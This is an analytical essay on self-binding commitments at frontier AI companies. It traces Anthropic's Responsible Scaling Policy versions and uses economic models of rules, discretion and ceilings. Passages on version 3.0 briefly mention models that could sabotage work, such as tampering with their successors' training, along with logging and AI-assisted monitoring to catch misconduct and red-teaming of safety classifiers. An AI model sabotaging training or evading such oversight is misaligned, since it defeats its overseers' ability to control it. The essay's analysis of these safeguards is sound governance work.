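# Fixed limits and revisable policies in the governance of frontier AI companies

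## What does it mean for an AI company to bind itself?

Frontier AI companies, the developers of the most capable AI systems, publish statements about what they will and will not do as their models grow more powerful. Such a statement is a commitment when it concerns the company's own future conduct. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made one of the best-known commitments in September 2023, when it promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safety and security measures in place that kept the risk at an acceptable level. It repeated the promise at the start of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), but removed that language in February 2026 (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). The old promise is still a good example because Anthropic wrote down in some detail who could change it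 and who would check that the company was keeping it, although it is harder to say who could enforce it.

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of the policy, proposed changes. The board of directors approved them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of financially disinterested trustees that elects directors of Anthropic. A procedure that decides who can change a commitment and how is called an amendment rule. Under this one, the trustees had to be consulted but could not veto changes. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the same rule, and the company's policy page (Anthropic, 2026) still listed that version as current on 2 December 2026. The changelog shows nine versions since 2023, five of them from 2026. Anthropic has used the same procedure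 both to loosen the policy and to tighten it. In May 2025 it loosened the policy by narrowing the range of insiders against whom it promised to protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). In April 2026 it tightened the policy by giving the trustees power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* recounts an exchange between the publication Obsolete and Anthropic about whether the company can change its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) at will. An Anthropic spokesperson rejected the suggestion that the RSP "can be updated at any time" and pointed to the defined process for updating it. That process does exist, but everyone whose approval it requires holds a position at the company.

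Checking was mostly internal as well. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the safeguards were good enough, then shared their decision with the board and the trustees before going ahead. Staff could report breaches anonymously. About once a year Anthropic was to commission an outside review, but only of whether it had followed its own procedures. A reviewer could confirm that a report on the safeguards existed and had reached the right people without judging whether the safeguards worked. Some earlier promises had even less oversight. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which scores companies on what they had publicly disclosed, identifies the lack of any way to monitor the 2023 commitments as a flaw.

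Version 2.2 gave outsiders no right to enforce it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI and finds that frontier companies' voluntary commitments have the weakest institutional design. It nonetheless describes them as the mechanism in effect for the most capable existing systems. Since version 2.2, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has required large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it, but they can still rewrite the framework.

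### Constraint, adaptation and ceilings

Governance by constraint means limiting future decisions in advance, with rules that the decision-maker cannot easily change. Governance by adaptation means relying on policies that everyone expects the company to revise as evidence and technology change. These working definitions mark the ends of a scale, since some rules are easier to change than others. Changing a rule is harder if it takes a board vote than if it takes an email from the chief executive, and much harder still if it takes an act of the legislature.

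The word "adaptive" has an older and wider use. Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, take it from environmental policy and apply it mainly to governments. They contrast traditional governance, which is slow, static and involves few actors, with adaptive governance, which is fast, dynamic and involves many. They would make minimum safety standards mandatory at any given time but let regulators improve them as knowledge grows.

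A ceiling is stricter than an ordinary constraint. It limits what a company may do in pursuit of any of its aims, and the company's current leaders cannot raise it on their own. A city council, for comparison, can repeal its own debt limit at its next meeting, but a debt limit in the state constitution binds the council however good its reasons for borrowing are.

The phrase "any of its aims" includes safety, because a company can loosen a limit for the sake of safety as well as for other organisational values. These values are the priorities that a company states and acts on, such as safety, speed, profit or its mission. In a footnote to the amendment rule in version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic said it might lower its own requirements if a rival was about to pass a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections. It reasoned that its contribution to the total risk would then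 be small, and said it would also admit the danger and press the US government to regulate. Wording that lets a company relax a commitment in stated conditions is an escape clause. Such a clause may have merits, but a limit that leaders can relax when they judge that doing so serves safety is not a ceiling, because the decision still depends on their values.

A company can also hold back without binding itself. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. In an essay that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), described a number of recent steps as voluntary and said the company hoped to formalize them over time. Until it does, the people who chose those steps can reverse them.

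Most real policies combine fixed limits with room for revision. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's RSP had firm thresholds but also an expectation of regular revision. Anthropic calls Version 3.4 "a living document", but still says in it that it will do some things whatever its rivals do, such as maintaining its existing protections against its models helping with chemical and biological weapons.

### Safety frameworks and if-then commitments

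The RSP was the first published safety framework, meaning a company's public policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. The idea came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities and that consulted with several parties on the idea in 2023. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop and pitch it, later joined Anthropic and led the 2026 rewrite. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) asked developers to specify what level of capability they could handle safely with their current protections, and at what point it would be too dangerous to continue. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not offer them as a substitute for regulation. It also recommended an escape clause from the start, because it feared that cautious developers would slow down while reckless ones did not.

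Anthropic published its policy on 19 September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, eight gave conditions for halting development, and all twelve provided for updating the framework itself.

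Most frameworks are built around the if-then commitment: if a model reaches a stated capability, stated safeguards must be in place. Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) gives an example in which the tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer of a model with that ability should not deploy it until a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, or even store it until terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights. Part of the appeal is political, because people who think the danger is close can expect strong protections soon, while those who think it is remote can expect little expense beyond some testing.

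Version 2.2 of the RSP turned this into a procedure. Anthropic would first check whether a new model was notably more capable than the last one to go through full testing. This meant either a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms, or six months' worth of accumulated improvements to an existing model. If so, Anthropic would test the model comprehensively against the thresholds. One threshold was the ability to give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to people with basic technical training, roughly an undergraduate science degree. Unless Anthropic could show that the model was far enough below the threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

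Crossing that threshold triggered the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which required defences against persistent attempts at misuse and against theft of the weights by non-state attackers. If these defences were not ready, Anthropic could use interim measures that gave the same assurance. If it could not do that either, it would withdraw the model from use or delete the weights, depending on which protection was missing, and it would not train models of equal or greater capability until the security standard was in place.

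In May 2025 the company switched on ASL-3 protections for the first time. Karnofsky (2026) explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it did so because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. It had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, but the procedure did not require any.

Karnofsky also says that the scheme always relied on embarrassment rather than ironclad promises, because a company that has publicly named the safeguards it thinks necessary will work hard to have them ready in time. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it likewise described the original policy as an internal "forcing function". On this account, an if-then commitment can be useful inside a company even if it doesn't bind the people who run it.

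### Who can amend and who can enforce

Besides adopting a safety framework, an AI company can bind itself in ways that depend on its legal form. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. Anthropic is a PBC. This requirement governs what its directors must consider but doesn't forbid any particular decision.

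The table gives the usual position for a company under US law, though the terms of a particular charter, trust or settlement can differ.

| Instrument | Who can amend it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Published principle | The company, at any time | Nobody directly, unless it misleads customers or investors in a way the law already prohibits |
| Safety framework | The company; at Anthropic the board, after consulting the LTBT | The company's own officers; in California also the state attorney general, where SB 53 applies |
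| Corporate charter | The board and the shareholders together, sometimes with the consent of a special class of shares | Shareholders and directors, through the courts |
| Trust | Whoever the trust agreement names, which may include the company or its shareholders | The trustees, by using their powers; a court, at the request of someone with standing (the legal right to bring a claim) |
| Contract | The parties, by agreement | Either party, and sometimes a third party whom the contract is meant to benefit |
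| Settlement with a state | The state and the company together, with a judge's approval if it is a court order | The state, usually through its attorney general |
| Statute | The legislature | The agency or official that the statute names; private citizens only if the statute lets them sue |

The top row has drawn some of the sharpest criticism. In *The Enlightened Absolutists*, Andrew Hall discusses the constitution Anthropic publishes for Claude, which states the principles the company wants its model to follow. He finds the document thoughtful but says it is not a constitution, because Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it and "can rewrite it tomorrow".

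A commitment can be enforceable while those it binds remain free to change it, so commitments do not get steadily stronger down the table. A contract is fully enforceable, but the two parties can agree to cancel it if the people it protects are not among them. Under SB 53, a state enforces a framework whose wording the developer can still change. An enforceable ceiling would need both enforcement and adequate limits on who can change it.

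### The two arguments

People who favour constraint worry about what a company will do when a promise becomes hard to keep. Commercial pressure gives it a strong incentive to conclude that a safeguard is excessive or that a rival's behaviour has changed the situation, and if it can amend its own promise, it also decides whether that conclusion is justified. Outsiders cannot easily tell an honest revision from a convenient one. The promise is then backed only by the company's wish to be believed next time, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* accordingly treats the 2026 revision as a matter of trust. People who favour constraint therefore want the company to settle the important limits early, before anyone knows what it will have to give up to keep them, and to give others the power to lift them.

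People who favour adaptation doubt that anyone can write the right rule early. Karnofsky grants that flexible policies leave room for motivated reasoning, but argues that in such a fast-changing field a binding promise can hold a company to measures that do little for safety. Staff then put off more urgent work to satisfy the letter of a requirement they think is pointless, and people who might have supported safety measures come to resent them. Reuel and Undheim raise a similar worry about law, since expert knowledge of AI can be out of date within months, while legislators may not revise a statute for five or ten years. Karnofsky wants outsiders to judge each revision on its merits, without a presumption against change. He wants it to be hard to change a good policy for a bad reason, but thinks making every policy hard to change is a poor way to achieve that.

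## When is a fixed rule better than discretion, and when is a ceiling better than both?

Economists have found conditions in which a fixed rule does better than discretion, and others in which the best arrangement is an upper limit with freedom of choice below it. It once seemed better to let capable, well-meaning policymakers decide each case as it came, because someone who keeps every option open can still do what a rule would have required, or do something else if that turns out better.

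### Time inconsistency

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, give the example of a flood plain. A government would rather nobody built houses there, but if houses did go up, it would pay for dams and levees to protect them. If it announces that it will build no defences, people who think ahead will build anyway, because they know that once the houses exist, the government's best choice will be to protect them. Each of the government's decisions is sensible when it is made, but together they lead to houses on the flood plain and a bill for the levees, which a law against building there would have prevented.

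Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is best at the outset but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. In a two-period model, people make a decision x₁ in the first period, based partly on the policy π₂ they expect the government to choose in the second. A government that waits until the second period to choose π₂ takes x₁ as given, so it ignores the effect of π₂ on x₁. A government that could fix π₂ at the start would take that effect into account. The two governments would choose the same policy only if later policy has no effect on earlier decisions, or if changes in those decisions make no difference to the outcome.

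Kydland and Prescott applied the same reasoning to inflation. In their model, unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected. Once expectations are set, the policymaker gains by pushing inflation a little above them. People foresee this and raise their expectations until the surprise disappears, so inflation ends up higher and unemployment stays at its natural rate.

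This problem does not require bad motives. Kydland and Prescott do not think policymakers are "stupid or evil", but they would still deny them discretion, because discretion means choosing whatever is best in the current situation. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that the problem arises even in a society where every household has the same tastes.

An AI company is in a similar position when other people act on its promises. Suppose it promises to stop training if its safeguards are not ready. Researchers may join the company because of that promise, and legislators may decide they can wait. If the safeguards then run late, both groups will already have acted, so continuing to train can look best even to leaders who made the promise sincerely. People who foresee this will trust the promise less from the start.

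The argument for binding a company applies only if someone relies on its promises. It applies even if the RSP is, as Karnofsky describes it, a way of getting safeguards finished on time, because the staff who build the safeguards rely on the promise too. If they expect the deadline to move, they have less reason to hurry.

Even so, Kydland and Prescott accepted that rules could change. They wanted the rules to be simple, so that everyone could see when a policymaker broke one, and slow and difficult to change except in emergencies. They suggested, for example, that Congress legislate the rules of monetary and fiscal policy, with each change taking effect only after two years. Under the same delay, none of the five versions of its policy that Anthropic issued in 2026 would be in force yet.

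### Ulysses and his crew

Self-binding can also change what an opponent does. Schelling writes in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". An army that burns the bridge behind it can no longer retreat, so an enemy has less reason to try to frighten it away. Schelling says he later saw this idea at work all the time during five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations.

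The usual example of self-binding is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The political theorist Jon Elster built a general account on this story, and in *Ulysses Revisited* he writes that people bind themselves against passion, changes in their preferences and time inconsistency. They may remove an option, attach a penalty to it, delay it, or keep themselves from learning that it exists. Companies can use some of the same methods. Deleting a model's weights removes an option, and requiring a board vote delays one.

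Many writers have also treated political constitutions as a people's protection against its own predictable mistakes. Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) quotes an early version from Spinoza, who compared Ulysses to kings who tell their judges to disobey any royal command that breaks established law. Spinoza thought that judges who refused such a command were obeying the king's lasting will, just as the sailors obeyed Ulysses by ignoring his shouts.

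By then Elster had come to doubt the comparison. In the book's *Preface and Acknowledgments* he credits the historian Jens Arup Seip, who had told him, "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster thinks that too stark, but closer to the truth than his earlier view that self-binding is the essence of constitution-making. He notes that Ulysses put wax in the rowers' ears as well as having himself tied to the mast.

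His doubt applies to companies as well. Founders who write a limit into a charter mostly bind later directors and investors, and a company that lobbies for a statute is asking the state to bind its rivals too. Unlike Ulysses, who agreed to the ropes, the people a charter binds years later may have agreed to very little. Such a limit may still be good, but the case for it then has to rest on something other than consent, such as the safety of people outside the company.

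Ulysses had two further advantages. His crew would refuse his orders, and he knew roughly where the danger began and ended, so they could untie him once the ship was past. Nobody can tell an AI company in advance where its danger ends. A limit strict enough to bind the company may also stop its leaders from changing course when they have good reason to.

### Delegating to someone who knows more

Economists who study delegation weigh these two costs against each other, in a line of work that Bengt Holmström started with *On The Theory of Delegation*. In their models, a principal has to leave a decision to an agent who knows more but wants something slightly different. The principal cannot pay the agent to choose well and can only decide in advance which choices to permit. For an AI company, the principal might be a legislature or the founders who write the charter, and the agent would be the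 company's current leaders.

The permitted choices could in principle form any set. In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) give conditions under which the best set is an interval, where the agent may choose anything between two limits. Those conditions hold when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. They can fail when the agent's preferences respond too little to the facts, for example if a company's leaders wanted much the same launch whatever the tests showed.

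Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, study a person who wants to save but will be tempted to spend. It would be best to remove every later choice if temptation were the only problem, and to keep every choice open if the person only expected to learn something new about their needs. When both are true, and nobody else can verify what the person has learned, the best arrangement includes a minimum level of saving. A tempted person would sometimes spend more than any genuine need could justify, so ruling out that much spending sacrifices no useful flexibility. The best minimum is somewhat stricter than that, so it sometimes stops a person who has a good reason to spend.

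The same mathematics applies to governments. Citizens value public spending g and private consumption c according to θU(g) + W(c), where θ is the current need for public services. Only the government observes θ, and it acts as though the need were θ/β, with β below 1, so it favors spending too much. Limiting spending is always best, and under one further condition a constitution needs only a simple cap. The more biased the government is, the tighter the cap should be.

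The further condition limits how quickly high values of θ can become unlikely, and it is not very demanding. If β is 0.8, it fails only where the probability density of θ falls by more than 6% for each 1% rise in θ. Where it fails, forbidding some choices in the middle of the range improves on a plain cap.

Ambrus and Egorov's *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"* corrected part of this analysis and showed that the best arrangement can include "money burning", in which people who report the greatest need must throw away some resources. A company's counterpart might be a limit that its leaders can exceed only after a long delay that benefits nobody, so that they would exceed it only for a strong reason.

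Forbidding the middle options can also make sense when only a few distinct sets of facts are possible. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2011) gives the example of jurors who think the defendant may have committed murder but definitely did not commit manslaughter. The judge's instructions forbid them to settle on manslaughter as a compromise. An if-then commitment is somewhat similar, since it rules out releasing a dangerous model with half the required safeguards.

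### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Let t be the best scale of deployment for a new AI system from the public's point of view. It is equally likely to take any value from 0, which means no release, to 1, the largest release anyone now thinks could be wise. The company's leaders learn t from their tests, but they prefer a larger release and choose t + b, where b is their bias. The loss is the squared distance between the scale they choose and t.

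A fixed rule that sets deployment at 0.5 doesn't use what the leaders know, and its average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. Under full discretion, the leaders use everything they know but overshoot by b every time, so the loss is b². Discretion is therefore better than the fixed rule when b is below about 0.29.

Now suppose the leaders may choose anything up to a ceiling c. They choose t + b when they can and c when they cannot, so the ceiling binds whenever t is above c − b. The average loss is

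b²(c − b) + b³/3 + (1 − c)³/3.

The term b²(c − b) is the loss when the ceiling does not bind and the leaders overshoot as usual. When it does bind, b³/3 is the loss from the overshoot that remains, and (1 − c)³/3 is the loss from holding deployment below t. The total loss is smallest when c = 1 − b, where it equals b² − 4b³/3. If b is 0.2, the best ceiling is 0.8. It binds when t is above 0.6, and the average t in those cases is also 0.8.

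| Bias b | Loss, fixed rule at 0.5 | Loss, full discretion | Best ceiling | Loss, best ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.8 | 0.029 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.6 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.5 | 0.083 |

This is Holmström's standard case. Anesi and Seidmann report that the best permitted range in this case runs from b to 1 − b and shrinks to the single point 1/2 once b reaches 1/2. The lower end has no effect because the leaders never want anything below b.

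When leaders are nearly unbiased, a ceiling adds little to discretion. When the bias b is 0.5, the ceiling always binds and does no better than the fixed rule. Its advantage over the better of the two alternatives is largest at a bias of about 0.29, where discretion and the fixed rule are equally bad. A ceiling is therefore most useful when leaders have valuable judgement but a noticeable bias in one direction.

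### When the technology changes

The best ceiling depends on the range of t, which can change after the ceiling is set. Suppose b stays at 0.2 and the ceiling at 0.8, but better safeguards make much larger releases wise, so that t now runs from 0.5 to 1.5. The ceiling then holds the company far below the best scale most of the time, and the average loss rises to about 0.121, three times the loss under discretion.

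Suppose instead that new systems are more dangerous than anyone thought, and t runs only from 0 to 0.5. The leaders then never want more than 0.7, so the ceiling never binds and protects nobody. It could even do harm if it reassured people outside the company.

| Range of t (b = 0.2) | Loss, old fixed rule (0.5) | Loss, discretion | Loss, old ceiling (0.8) | Loss, best new ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
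| 0 to 1 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.029 (ceiling stays at 0.8) |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.333 | 0.040 | 0.121 | 0.029 (ceiling at 1.3) |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.019 (ceiling at 0.3) |

These figures support much of the case for adaptation. Discretion loses 0.040 in every row because the leaders see t however far its range moves. An old ceiling beats discretion only while the top of the range is less than 2b (here 0.4) above the ceiling. The top starts 0.2 above it, so the advantage is gone once the range moves up by another 0.2.

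The figures also assume that the leaders' bias, b, stays the same while everything else changes. As AI systems become more capable, the money at stake grows, and b may grow with it. With t between 0.5 and 1.5, the outdated ceiling is better than discretion once b exceeds about 0.35.

Resetting the ceiling restores its advantage in both cases, but someone has to reset it. If the leaders do, the result is discretion again. If outsiders do, they need to know how far the range has moved, and the leaders are best placed to tell them. Much therefore depends on the amendment procedure. The rule cannot specify every future adjustment in advance, since even fiscal constitutions, as Halac and Yared observe, cannot prescribe a policy for every contingency.

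One response is to set a looser limit from the start. Laussel and Long (2019) study voters who write a constitution for a future politician, and find that the more uncertain the state of the world is, the wider the politician's permitted range should be. By that reasoning, fast and unpredictable progress in AI is an argument for a higher ceiling, though not for having none.

### What the model leaves out

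In the example, the leaders cannot go above 0.8. A real ceiling needs someone able and willing to stop them, even when they argue that this case is different. Alonso and Matouschek (2007), in *Relational delegation*, examine a principal with a limited ability to keep its promises about how much freedom to allow an agent. They find that a threshold is still the best arrangement when the agent's bias is small. In part of their analysis, the principal's ability to keep its promises comes from dealing with the agent repeatedly, so it rests on something like reputation.

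The example also assumes that whoever sets the ceiling knows b. In practice, leaders may not recognise their own bias, and outsiders will disagree about it. The effect of a mistake depends on its direction. If the principal thinks b is 0.2 but it is really 0.4, the loss under the ceiling of 0.8 is 0.088, still far below the 0.160 lost under discretion. If the principal thinks b is 0.4 but it is really 0.2, the loss under the ceiling of 0.6 is 0.040, the same as under discretion, so overestimating the leaders' bias by a factor of two removes the ceiling's whole benefit.

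A principal who doesn't know the agent's bias, b, does not necessarily need a complicated rule. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, shows that a principal who minds large errors enough should set the same cap for every agent, whatever the spread of possible biases. Alonso, Gan and Hu (2026), in *Robust Delegation*, judge each set of permitted actions by its worst case and find that an interval is always best when the decision has a single dimension. They also find that uncertainty about the agent's preferences can justify giving the agent more freedom, even to take actions the principal would never choose. Both results favour simple limits, but they do not settle how tight a limit should be.

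The example has only one company. If customers can move to a less careful rival, a ceiling on one company may do little to reduce total deployment, and the best scale for that company may depend on what its rivals do. Schelling's idea is less useful here than it might seem. Burning the bridge puts pressure on the enemy because it makes the army certain to fight, but a company that promises to stop at a fixed point whatever its rivals do gives them nothing to fear, and may even leave them more customers to win. A promise to stop only if they stop too gives them a reason to hold back, provided they believe that the company will stop if they do and will keep going if they don't.

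Squared loss also treats deploying too much and deploying too little as equally bad. But deploying too much can cause a catastrophe that nobody can undo, while a company can often make up for a late product. If overshooting t counts four times as heavily as falling short of it by the same amount, with b still at 0.2 and t running from 0 to 1, the best ceiling drops from 0.8 to 0.6.

The change matters even more for the outdated ceiling. With t between 0.5 and 1.5, a ceiling of 0.8 now loses 0.141 and discretion loses 0.160, so the ceiling is better despite being badly out of date. Discretion is better if overshooting counts less than about 3.4 times as heavily as falling short. Delay can also do permanent harm, for instance to patients who die waiting for a treatment, and anyone who gives that harm enough weight will put the ratio below 3.4 and prefer discretion.

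## What happened when Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause?

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind. It did not need anyone else's approval to do so. Anthropic publishes each version of its Responsible Scaling Policy with a list of changes, so outsiders can trace the promise from its first wording to its removal.

### The promise and its exceptions

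The 2023 policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which were stricter for more capable models. Anthropic said in 2026 that it had described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away. It had also suspected that it could not provide some of the later safeguards, such as strong protection against misuse by states, on its own, and had hoped that governments would be ready to help by then. Anthropic had therefore promised to stop unless it met standards it had not yet written and might be unable to meet without help.

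Williams and Freund, writing for the AI policy research organisation GovAI, read this as a commitment to pause, though they note that people still disagree about how strong it was.

The first version said Anthropic might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent and AI would help to prevent it. In October 2024, version 2.0 replaced this with a wider exception, which was still in version 2.2. The new exception did not require the rival to be a bad actor or a catastrophe to be imminent.

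Version 2.0 loosened other requirements too, partly because Anthropic had found small breaches when it reviewed the policy's first year. For instance, the company had finished one round of tests three days late and had run others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that its policy needed more flexibility. It extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six and replaced detailed lists of ASL-3 safeguards with descriptions of what the safeguards had to achieve. But it also added a threshold for models that could speed up AI research and began to require a positive argument that a model was far enough below each threshold.

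In March 2025, version 2.1 split the AI research threshold in two and added another for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons. It also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time Anthropic built models at the level below.

### From ASL-3 to the rewrite

When Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections in May 2025, the if-then scheme worked roughly as its designers intended. The company had built classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content, and later judged that it had been able to do this alone at reasonable cost.

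The scheme did less to persuade governments and other companies, although Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to show them. Its models instead entered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity", in which they passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but the tests could not establish how high the risk was. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available before such studies finish.

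The next threshold, the lower of the two for AI research, was the ability to do the work of an entry-level researcher. Once a model reached it, Anthropic would have to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had mitigated the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026 the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. Version 3.0 removed the threshold two weeks later.

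The timing looks bad, since a company biased towards release would want to drop a threshold just as its models approached it. But an honest company would also discover at that point that it could not measure the threshold well. The dates alone don't show which explanation is right, though the sabotage report counts somewhat in Anthropic's favour, because the company went beyond what the policy required.

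Anthropic gave a different main reason for the rewrite. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. It withdrew the promise before a missing safeguard had forced it to choose between pausing and invoking the escape clause. Karnofsky had further reasons for the rewrite, mostly about how rigid rules worked inside the company.

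### What version 3.0 put in its place

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

The firmest of Anthropic's own commitments is to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. For models with the opportunity to commit sabotage, such as tampering with the training of their successors, it promises to describe their capabilities, its monitoring and the remaining risk. For models that could automate research, it promises a series of projects, including logging all critical AI development inside the company and using AI to search the logs for misconduct by people or AI systems. Apart from the weapons safeguards, these are mostly promises to work on a problem and report on it. Williams and Freund point out that it is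 unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to keep these promises.

The industry-wide recommendations are much more demanding. A developer whose models could automate research should make "a strong argument" that nobody will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing them. The argument should cover teams backed by leading states and the developer's own staff, up to the chief executive. Anthropic thinks that, ideally, third parties would decide which arguments are adequate.

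The Frontier Safety Roadmap sits between the two. It is a public list of dated goals that Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". One goal in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* was for Anthropic to find ways round its own weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding such weaknesses. The target date was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic recorded the goal as completed on 6 October 2026. The company can change its goals, but says it will try not to lower one only because it cannot reach it.

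The other new instrument is the Risk Report, due every three to six months. It covers all the company's public models, along with internal ones that pose significant additional risks, whereas a system card describes a single model at its release. In each report, Anthropic must explain why it believes the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), for example, divides its case on misaligned models into eight claims, lists ways the case could be wrong, and includes Claude's review of the assessment.

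The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report and then inform the board and the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board and the trustees must both approve a report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, meaning the argument that Anthropic adds relatively little to the danger that rivals' models already pose. This requirement gives the trustees a veto that they do not have over the policy itself, but the board could remove it by amending the policy.

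Anthropic must get an outside review of a report only when the report covers a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, and is so heavily redacted that readers cannot judge its conclusions for themselves. The company decides whether a model is highly capable, and the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trustees can each declare a report significantly redacted. A reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic, sees a nearly complete text and may publish criticism of the company, but not its confidential information. In February 2026 none of Anthropic's models required such a review, but the company was already running trial reviews.

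Anthropic still commits to pausing in two situations, described in an appendix about competitors. If Anthropic has or is about to have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that nobody else soon will, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs. If a single competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

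The second promise resembles the kind of conditional promise that can give rivals a reason to hold back. But it applies only if every relevant competitor is careful, so a single reckless company would release Anthropic from it.

### Old and new wording

The table compares version 3.0 with version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last to contain the old promise.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
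|---|---|---|
| Pausing | A commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" safeguards keep the risk acceptable | On the industry-wide recommendations: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
| Security against state attackers | An "ASL-4" security standard for higher levels of capability, which Anthropic never clearly defined | A recommendation to the industry of "security roughly in line with RAND SL4" |
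| Automated AI research | A lower threshold, the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher", and a higher one, "dramatic acceleration" | One threshold, the ability to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |

SL4, a level on a scale from the research organisation RAND, would protect a model's weights against theft by state-level attackers. The next level up, SL5, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable of these attackers, and RAND considers that level "currently not possible".

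Some of these changes are less drastic than they look. The single research threshold in version 3.0 uses the definition Anthropic had already been applying to the higher of the two old thresholds. The company kept its ASL-3 protections and still uses the ASL labels for its existing safeguards. The stronger commitments were already conditional, because the escape clause applied to everything in version 2.2, and calling them recommendations makes that clearer.

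Anthropic did remove other parts of the policy. It no longer has to write an affirmative case when a model can replace a junior researcher. It used to specify safeguards for two levels of capability and now does so only for the next one. It also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the list of risks without explanation.

Williams and Freund observe that the most important change is to the default. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not have similar ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when Anthropic cannot tell how careful its rivals are, because the old policy kept it bound to the strong safeguards in that situation and the new one leaves it free to go ahead. Anthropic expects that it will often lack this information.

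### GovAI's assessment

Williams and Freund, giving their own views rather than GovAI's, describe their first reaction as "rather negative". They thought that without the commitment to pause, Anthropic was more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown that the company took the danger seriously and might have moved others to act. A report in which the company admitted to unacceptable risk and then justified the release would attract less attention. But they were less worried than other critics, because they had never thought a pause likely.

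They also worried that companies that had copied Anthropic's framework might now weaken their own without adding anything to make up for it, and that some people had lost trust in Anthropic because it had let them think the promise was binding. They thought the company could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its Roadmap goals or board approval before it deployed models above a certain capability. They also thought that if Anthropic believed only regulation could solve the problem of competition, it should have been pressing harder for regulation.

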